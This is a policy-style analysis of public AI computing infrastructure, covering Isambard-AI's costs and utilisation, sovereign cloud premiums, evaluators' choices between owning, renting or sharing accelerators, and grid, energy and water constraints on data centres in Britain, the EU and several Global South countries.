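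Early use of Isambard-AI was low. Between January and early June 2025, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 accelerator-hours on its first phase, which had 168 chips, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. Those chips could have supplied about 630,000 hours, so the projects used 16% of the time available. If the full machine were used at the same rate, each accelerator-hour used would cost nearly £8.

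The 16% is probably too low even for the first phase. Alam counted more than 100 projects by April 2025, so the 100,000 hours may leave out some users, and people often use a pilot system lightly while its operators are still testing it. Officials allocate time through a portal that can also show how projects use it, so the government could publish a monthly utilisation rate with little extra work. Taxpayers would then know whether they were paying nearer £1.57 or £3.14.

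### How fast the hardware ages

Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, so three to five generations will come out during a machine's five-year life. If the performance of leading company systems kept growing 2.7-fold a year, as it did until early 2025, a machine that matched the top system on its first day would have less than a hundredth of the top system's performance five years later.

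A chip can keep its rental value even as newer chips outrank it. Sarı found that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while rents for the 2020–23 group rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of listings changes from month to month, but the shortage seems to have kept the H100 generation valuable for longer than its owners could have expected.

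At Cambridge, the newer Zenith may already be replacing Dawn. UKRI now offers applicants for its 10,000-hour grants only Isambard-AI or Zenith. The UK government still lists Dawn as part of the AIRR, though, so it may not have closed.

In July 2025 the UK government warned of a "cliff-edge" because most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. It promised longer-term funding and regular replacements. A state that wants a machine like Isambard-AI permanently should therefore budget about £60 million a year instead of treating £225 million as a single purchase.

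Ageing hardware matters less for testing models than for training frontier models. An older accelerator can still run the same test, though more slowly, if the model fits in memory. The main problem for evaluators is that open-weight models keep growing, so each new one may need more of the older accelerators.

### Public budgets and hyperscaler spending

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast about $650 billion in combined capital spending for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Several have since raised their plans. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* gives $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet and $130–145 billion for Meta. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the second quarter. If Microsoft kept up that pace for a year, the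 four companies would spend more than $700 billion in total.

Britain has committed up to £2 billion to public computing between 2025 and 2030, including £750 million for a supercomputer service in Edinburgh. At its planned rate of capital spending, Amazon would spend more than £2 billion in less than five days. Some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses rather than AI, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

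The gap largely rules out competing to train frontier models. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about 6 million accelerator-hours for roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁸ operations an hour on each superchip. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 11 weeks and cost about £16 million at £1.57 per superchip-hour. A run ten times larger would take more than two years. Developers also need computing power for experiments and failed runs.

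Testing a model costs much less than training it. A set of 800 long cyber tests on a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which at the same efficiency is 8,000 accelerator-hours, or £13,000. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the tests would cost about £126,000 and take 0.2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

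The hyperscalers' spending still affects evaluators through prices and shortages. Amazon raised its 2026 budget partly because memory had become more expensive, and public buyers pay for the same scarce memory. According to Raconteur, customers had booked all rental capacity on Nvidia's two latest chip generations until August or September 2026. An evaluator with the money to rent 64 accelerators in the week of a model's release might have found none available.

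### The extra price of a sovereign cloud

Renting from a sovereign cloud may cost more than renting from an ordinary one. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for CADA, the proposed EU cloud law, brings together several estimates:

| Comparison | Extra price |
|---|---|
| Google's sovereign cloud, list price | 10–20% |
| Oracle's EU sovereign cloud, list price | 15–30% |
| Microsoft's Azure Government, list price | 15–25% |
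| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud against its Frankfurt region, six services | 15% on average |
| Bids in real tenders, seen in confidence | from 10% less to 12% more |

The list prices come from the consulting firm BCG. Azure Government serves American public bodies, so it is only an indirect guide to European prices. The Amazon figure is more useful because it compares the same company's services in two places. But the six services include storage, databases and general computing, so the premium for AI accelerators could differ.

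The tender figures describe price differences "for the same level of sovereign service". They suggest that suppliers compete on price once a buyer has set its requirements, but they don't show how much the requirements add to the price. European providers told the Commission that sovereignty should not raise their prices and that they could undercut ordinary foreign services, but they have a commercial interest in saying so because a law might bring them customers. The 25–40% premium for France's SecNumCloud services is higher than most of these estimates.

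Suppliers' costs depend heavily on what they have already built. One European specialist told the Commission it was investing €1.5 billion, including hardware, in a broad range of sovereign services. Another, which already ran ordinary cloud services, expected to spend €20–40 million adapting them. The second company could recover its costs by charging a much smaller premium.

Keeping secret test questions away from a foreign owner would cost an evaluator relatively little. Four weeks on 64 accelerators would cost about $101,000 at $2.35 per accelerator-hour, and a 15% premium would add about $15,000.

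### What it costs to move public services

Moving existing services means paying programmers to adapt and test each system, as well as paying for machines. The European Commission estimates that moving a small application from one cloud to another takes 50 working days and costs €20,000–50,000. A medium-sized one takes 400 days and costs €200,000, and a large one takes 1,000 days and costs €500,000. The cost is much the same whether or not the new cloud is sovereign.

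These figures explain the Commission's estimate of €4.7–6 million for a medium-sized municipality. The Commission assumes the municipality has 200 systems and moves 60 of them, roughly 42 small, 17 medium-sized and one large. The medium-sized systems account for €3.4 million, more than half the total.

That estimate may be too high. The Commission assumes that 70% of the 60 systems need only level 1 of the proposed law, which the large American clouds can generally meet. If the municipality moved only the other 30%, and those were similarly complex, it would pay about €1.4–1.8 million. But around 70% of public-sector uses still run on the authorities' own machines, and the Commission thinks moving one of those to a cloud takes about one and a half times as much work.

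For a heavily used system, the yearly price can matter more than the cost of moving it. One of the Commission's real examples is an application that costs €2 million a year with a large cloud provider. Moving it would take two people six months, which would cost roughly €110,000 at the €500 a day per person implied by the other estimates. A 15% premium on the annual bill would cost the authority €300,000 a year.

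The Commission expects about 6,400 public bodies across the EU to spend €3–15 billion on such moves over three years from 2030. Other costs bring the total for public authorities to €4–18 billion. Agence Europe reported a much lower total of €820 million to €4.4 billion for a voluntary version of the scheme, in which fewer authorities would take part.

The Commission also predicts savings of €21–61 billion over ten years, which would more than cover the cost. A large part depends on governments buying cloud services together, at discounts that start at 10% and grow to between 20% and 40%. Some of the rest comes from greater use of open-source software. The Commission assumes that joint buying would give governments enough bargaining power to get those discounts, but they could seek them without any sovereignty rules. The savings are therefore a better argument for joint purchasing than for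 moving to sovereign clouds.

### When an evaluator should own, rent or share

For an evaluator of open-weight models, the cheapest choice depends mainly on how many weeks a year the machines would be busy.

At Isambard-AI's costs, owning 64 accelerators costs about £705,000 ($916,000) a year, whether or not anyone uses them. Renting the same number at $2.35 an hour each costs about $25,000 a week, so owning becomes cheaper after 36 weeks of use a year. At Amazon's higher prepaid price, owning becomes cheaper after 14 weeks. A separate cluster of 64 would probably cost more per accelerator than Isambard-AI, because a small machine still needs engineers and security staff.

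Renting therefore suits an evaluator who runs a few large tests a year and can book ahead. It is less attractive for one who must be ready to test any new release, because reserving 64 accelerators all year at $2.35 an hour each would cost $1.3 million. Even companies with very large budgets rent on long contracts. Meta has committed $279 billion to future data centre leases, according to EMARKETER.

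A guaranteed slot on an existing public machine is usually the best value. Four weeks on 64 of Isambard-AI's accelerators would cost about £68,000 at £1.57 an hour each, and other users would fill the machine for the rest of the year. Even if the evaluator pays nothing, the state gives something up, because every call for computing time is oversubscribed and the tests would displace other research.

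The British government plans to own supercomputers for training and critical work, and to rent cloud capacity for sudden peaks and for running models. The cloud contract that DSIT planned in February is worth up to £214 million before VAT. If DSIT spent it all on renting accelerators at $2.35 an hour, it would get about 119 million hours, or two and a half years of Isambard-AI's maximum output. The broker's fees would reduce that total, but by renting, the state could move to newer chips without waiting for its own to wear out.

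Several countries could also share a cluster. Four testing institutes that each needed 64 accelerators for ten weeks a year could together use the same 64 for 40 weeks, enough to make owning cheaper than renting at $2.35. But they would all want the cluster in the same week, when an important model comes out. They could avoid this by dividing up the tests and sharing the results, much as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Each country could then run its most secret tests on a small cluster of its own.

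## Electricity, grid connections and water

A government needs a site with enough electricity to run a large group of accelerators. Getting that supply can take longer than constructing the building.

### From chips to megawatts

Isambard-AI has a 5-megawatt site and 5,448 superchips, or about 0.92 kilowatts per superchip. Nvidia's DGX H100 server needs more per chip. It holds eight accelerators and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to Syed, Silaghi and colleagues' *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). That is up to about 1.28 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans.

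The building adds to this, mainly through cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power the whole site draws divided by the power its computers draw. If the computers draw 10 megawatts and the site draws 12, the PUE is 1.2. The world average is 1.41, but the largest cloud companies achieve about 1.14 and ordinary company data centres average 1.92. At a PUE of 1.2, an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts.

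A site with a low PUE can still be wasteful. Some sites lower their PUE by evaporating water for cooling, which takes less electricity than running mechanical chillers. PUE also does not measure whether the computers are doing useful work, so a machine full of idle chips can have a low PUE.

Newer chips use more power. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation draws about 120 kilowatts for 72 accelerators, or roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling. The table shows the difference this makes, assuming full power all year.

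| Installation | Power at 1.5 kW per chip | Power at 2 kW per chip | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 accelerators, enough to serve Kimi K3 | 0.1 MW | 0.13 MW | 0.8–1.1 GWh |
| The smallest EU gigafactory, if it has 72,000 chips | 108 MW | 144 MW | 0.9–1.3 TWh |
| 100,000 accelerators | 150 MW | 200 MW | 1.3–1.8 TWh |

An evaluator therefore needs very little electricity. Running tests on 64 accelerators for four weeks would use about 65 megawatt-hours at the lower figure, roughly what two dozen British homes use in a year. An existing university or commercial data centre could supply that without a new grid connection. Electricity becomes a serious limit only when a state wants to train large models or run them for millions of people.

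In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Their use grew 17% in 2025, while use by data centres that specialise in AI grew 50%. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are giving AI much heavier work. A reasoning or agent task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

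### Why the grid takes longer than the building

A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Before connecting it, the network operator must check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they cannot, someone has to order transformers, build a substation and perhaps put up a new line, which needs its own planning permission. A region with plenty of power stations may still be unable to deliver another 100 megawatts to a particular town.

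In Britain, the industry association techUK (2026) reports waits of up to eight years for a grid connection. Figures for other countries are older but similar. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that large new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years. Developers in crowded parts of the Netherlands have waited up to ten years, and Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s.

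British developers have also had to rely on the regulated network companies to build high-voltage equipment. *The new race for power*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes plans by the energy regulator, Ofgem, to let large users build their own substations and lines. This could help developers with money and engineers, though they would still have to buy scarce transformers.

The queue for grid connections itself causes delay. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on reforming the queue, reports that the demand waiting to connect in Great Britain grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025. About 315 data centre projects account for 73 gigawatts of that. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) puts the country's peak demand at 45 gigawatts and reports that only about 2 gigawatts of data centres have a connection.

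Ofgem thinks many of the projects in the grid connection queue will never be built. A place in the queue costs little, but land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. A developer can apply for several sites, sell one and abandon the rest. Owners of at least 9 gigawatts of planned battery projects have changed their applications to data centres. Network companies have to plan for every project in the queue, and genuine projects wait behind speculative ones.

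Ofgem has proposed a returnable fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt for data centres above 40 megawatts. A 150-megawatt project would have to put up between £36 million and £107 million, which it would lose if it dropped out. Developers would also have to show that they have a credible customer and have ordered the main electrical equipment. Ofgem planned to decide on the proposals later in 2026.

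Public supercomputers are small by comparison. Isambard-AI would fall into Ofgem's smallest size band, which makes up 0.1% of the data centre queue. Even the £750 million machine that Britain plans to open in 2028 would stay below the fee's threshold at its full 20–30 megawatts. A small project can still be delayed if it needs the same substation as a large one.

Nscale, a British AI cloud company, planned a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as the main customer. The site will not get power until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026), and Microsoft has pulled out. The chips Nscale ordered for a 2027 opening would be several generations old by the time power arrives.

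Developers can bypass the grid by generating electricity on site, usually with gas. The IEA calculates that they would need 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand to make the power reliable, and gas turbines are in short supply.

Another option is a flexible connection, where the data centre gets power sooner if it agrees to use less when the grid is busy. This suits public research machines, because most of their jobs already wait in a queue and many can pause. It is much less suitable for a hospital's AI service or an urgent test of a new model.

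### Britain's AI Growth Zones

In DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the UK government called grid connections the "single biggest blocker". A growth zone is an area where the government promises AI data centres faster planning decisions and better access to power. Each zone must show it can support at least 500 megawatts.

The government plans to reserve grid capacity for the zones and give them priority when other projects leave the queue. It says its reforms will deliver power up to five years sooner. From April 2027 it plans to cut electricity prices for data centres in places where extra demand helps the grid, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more than the lines to England can carry, so using the power nearby saves money. A 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year,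 which at the Scottish rate assumes it runs at about three-quarters of its capacity.

So far the zones have delivered little that anyone can use. By January 2026 the government had named five and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that these figures are mostly commitments and forecasts. The South Wales zone has its first announced customer, the AI cloud company Nebius, and a £300 million financing package is paying for an expansion in Lanarkshire.

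Culham in Oxfordshire, the first zone, is the most telling case because a closed fusion experiment left it with a strong electricity supply. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that the surrounding district granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. Good access to power was evidently not enough to increase permissions, but one year of planning data is a weak test because developers may still be preparing applications.

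In North Tyneside the number of permissions rose from four to ten, but many of those projects were under way before the area became a zone. The government had said the North East zone could attract £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) says the £20 billion was an official estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity, and that ten large data centres there already had permission.

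HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant*, published in October 2026, offers "strategic" data centres extra government help, including with grid connections, if they meet conditions on energy, water, and local jobs and spending. The day after it was published, the research group Science Works reported that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant (Koopman, 2026, *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Faster grid connections will not solve a lack of customers.

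### Europe's acceleration zones and LUMI

CADA, the proposed EU cloud law, has a similar scheme, part of a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Member states where companies are building data centres would have to name at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. In the text published by the Council of the EU, each state would assess the whole zone in advance and issue a basic permit for it. A data centre would then need separate permits only for whatever the basic permit did not cover, and officials would have 12 months to decide on a complete application.

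The 12-month limit covers permits, but the articles on these zones set no deadline for a grid connection. A developer could have permission after a year and still wait several more years for power. States would have to consider grid capacity when choosing a zone, and network operators would have to account for the zones in their plans. That may prevent the worst delays if states choose places with spare capacity. CADA is not yet law, so the zones have had no effect so far.

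The Commission could also name individual data centres as strategic projects if they met two of five criteria. A public supercomputer would easily meet one by supporting research or other public services. It could meet another by using European chips, helping to stabilise the grid or relieving a local shortage of computing power.

LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, stands on the site of a closed paper mill that already had a strong grid connection. It opened in 2022, has almost 12,000 AMD accelerators and runs on hydropower. The town's district heating network takes its waste heat, which the designers expected to meet about a fifth of local demand.

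LUMI is the only one of these schemes with a large public AI machine in operation, but few places can copy it. Reusing heat requires a nearby network of hot-water pipes, which most British towns lack. Buying hydropower also does less for the climate if another customer then has to use dirtier electricity, although this matters less where most electricity is already clean.

### The Global South study

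Syed and colleagues examined how sovereign computing would harm the environment in the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. They chose these countries to cover rich and poor states with different levels of environmental risk.

They did not measure real data centres. They modelled clusters of 256 and 1,024 H100 accelerators, using Nvidia's power figures, published rates of water use and the carbon emissions of each country's grid. For the larger cluster, the calculation goes like this:

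1. 128 servers at 10.2 kilowatts each draw 1.31 megawatts.
2. At a PUE of 1.8, typical of an ordinary data centre in a hot climate, the site draws 2.35 megawatts.
3. Over a year, that comes to about 20,600 megawatt-hours.
4. Multiplying this by the grid's emissions per megawatt-hour gives the carbon dioxide. Multiplying the computers' own electricity use by a rate of water use gives the water.

| Country | Carbon dioxide a year | Water a year with evaporative cooling |
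|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 tonnes | 32.0 million litres |
| India | 13,795 tonnes | 22.9 million litres |
| UAE | 9,624 tonnes | 34.3 million litres |
| Kenya | 1,964 tonnes | 13.7 million litres |
| Sweden, for comparison | 412 tonnes | not given |

The same computing work produces 35 times as much carbon dioxide in Bangladesh as in Sweden, because Bangladesh gets almost all its electricity from fossil fuels, while Sweden relies mainly on hydropower and nuclear power. Emissions are also low in Kenya because about 90% of its electricity is clean, much of it geothermal.

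Syed and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates and treat the power figures as a lower bound. But the true totals could easily be lower, because 10.2 kilowatts is the most a server draws and few clusters run at full power all year. The ranking by carbon is more reliable, because the dirtiest of the four grids emits 7.3 times as much per unit of electricity as the cleanest, a much wider range than any plausible difference in PUE. The comparison may even understate how much more carbon Bangladesh would emit than Sweden, since it assumes a PUE of 1.8 for both, and a modern data centre in Sweden would probably have a lower one.

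Water use depends more on the owner's choices. In the UAE, immersing the chips in a cooling liquid would cut water use from 34.3 million litres to 0.57 million. This matters because the country scores 4.82 out of 5 for water stress and gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination, which takes a lot of energy. Bangladesh has plenty of water, but more than a fifth of its land floods in an average year and arsenic contaminates much of its groundwater. Its draft AI policy calls for central purchasing of accelerators but doesn't discuss where to put them.

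The amount of computing matters even more than the location. Training a frontier model on 25,000 accelerators for 90 days would use 68,850 megawatt-hours of electricity, while adapting a small model on eight accelerators for a week would use 1.7 megawatt-hours. Syed and colleagues conclude that poorer countries should prefer small models and share regional data centres.

They also argue that no country can maximize AI sovereignty, minimize environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Four cases are too few to establish such a rule, and their own comparison suggests that a rich country with a clean grid, such as Sweden, may come close to achieving all three. Countries without those advantages do face a conflict between these goals.

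### Domestic siting and efficient siting

Computing may produce the lowest emissions when the data centre is in another country. Bangladesh could cut the emissions from its computing by 97% by using a data centre in Sweden, but it would then depend on Swedish courts, Swedish export rules and the cables connecting the two countries. A state that insists on domestic data centres avoids that dependence but may accept dirtier power or scarcer water.

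The extra emissions from computing at home depend on which work a government keeps there. Using the study's assumptions, four weeks of tests on 64 accelerators would emit about 69 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Bangladesh and 2 tonnes in Sweden. A government could reasonably accept an extra 67 tonnes to keep secret test questions inside the country. The extra emissions from training large models at home would be much harder to justify, and training does not need to happen near a model's users.

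States can also share a supercomputer or negotiate legal protection for servers abroad. Finland shares the LUMI supercomputer with other European countries, including Belgium, Poland and Switzerland, so they get computing time on a clean and efficient machine without building their own. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the servers protection similar to an embassy's. A similar treaty could cover accelerators, though the host country would still control the electricity supply.

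HM Treasury estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of domestic AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect the national interest. That is about 13% of Great Britain's peak electricity demand and 1,200 times the capacity of Isambard-AI's site. The Treasury wants this capacity to secure access to models and to make Britain resilient if the world runs short of computing power. Those may be good reasons, but testing AI models would take only a tiny part of the 6 gigawatts, so the need for accountable AI cannot justify building the rest.

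### Local opposition

People near a proposed data centre may worry about noise, water, electricity bills and lost land, while most of its users live elsewhere. The IEA thinks data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but can lower them where the grid has spare capacity and a large new customer shares the fixed costs. Residents therefore have reason to ask how a data centre would affect prices in their own area, which a national average would not show.

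Giving data centres priority for grid connections can delay other projects, because moving a growth zone to the front of the queue does not by itself add capacity. *Grid Crunch* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports a warning from British housebuilders that new homes could face an effective "moratorium" unless they get priority too.

The government offers communities a share of the benefits. English councils will keep all the growth in business taxes from growth zones for 25 years, perhaps £5–10 million per site each year, and strategic data centres must have an agreed plan for local investment. Residents have had less say in whether to host the zones. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that the government held no national public consultation on them. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses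 or their associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after choosing those groups' areas as zones.

Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns for openness in government, wants a pause on new AI data centres until rules are stricter, but ministers have refused to slow down. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November the growth minister said construction would continue because data centres are "essential infrastructure".

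A pause would also stop public machines unless it exempted them. Opponents might accept an exemption for a 5-megawatt research computer, but would have less reason to accept one for a gigafactory that rents most of its capacity to private companies.

### What public owners disclose

Public owners usually reveal more about a particular machine than private companies do. The operators of JUPITER and Alps published the power their computers drew in a standard speed test, and the price and number of chips of Isambard-AI are public. In Britain, public authorities must also release environmental information on request, including energy use and emissions, unless they have a legal reason to refuse. Most private companies have no such duty. Some publish figures anyway, as Google does for the efficiency of individual data centres, but they can choose what to include.

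New rules are narrowing this difference. The EU already requires most data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use each year, though it publishes only combined figures. Under Britain's covenant, strategic data centres should report annually on energy, water, emissions and heat reuse. The covenant only encourages existing operators to report, so those with the worst figures can keep them private.

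Public involvement does not guarantee openness. The British government has not published national assessments of the growth zones' environmental and social effects, and Spotlight on Corruption had to use a freedom of information request to find out what the £20 billion figure for the North East meant. Speed tests measure a machine's power draw for only a few hours, so they don't show how much electricity and water it uses in a year. Governments could require operators of publicly funded machines to publish those yearly totals for each machine, so that residents could see what it takes from the local grid and water supply.
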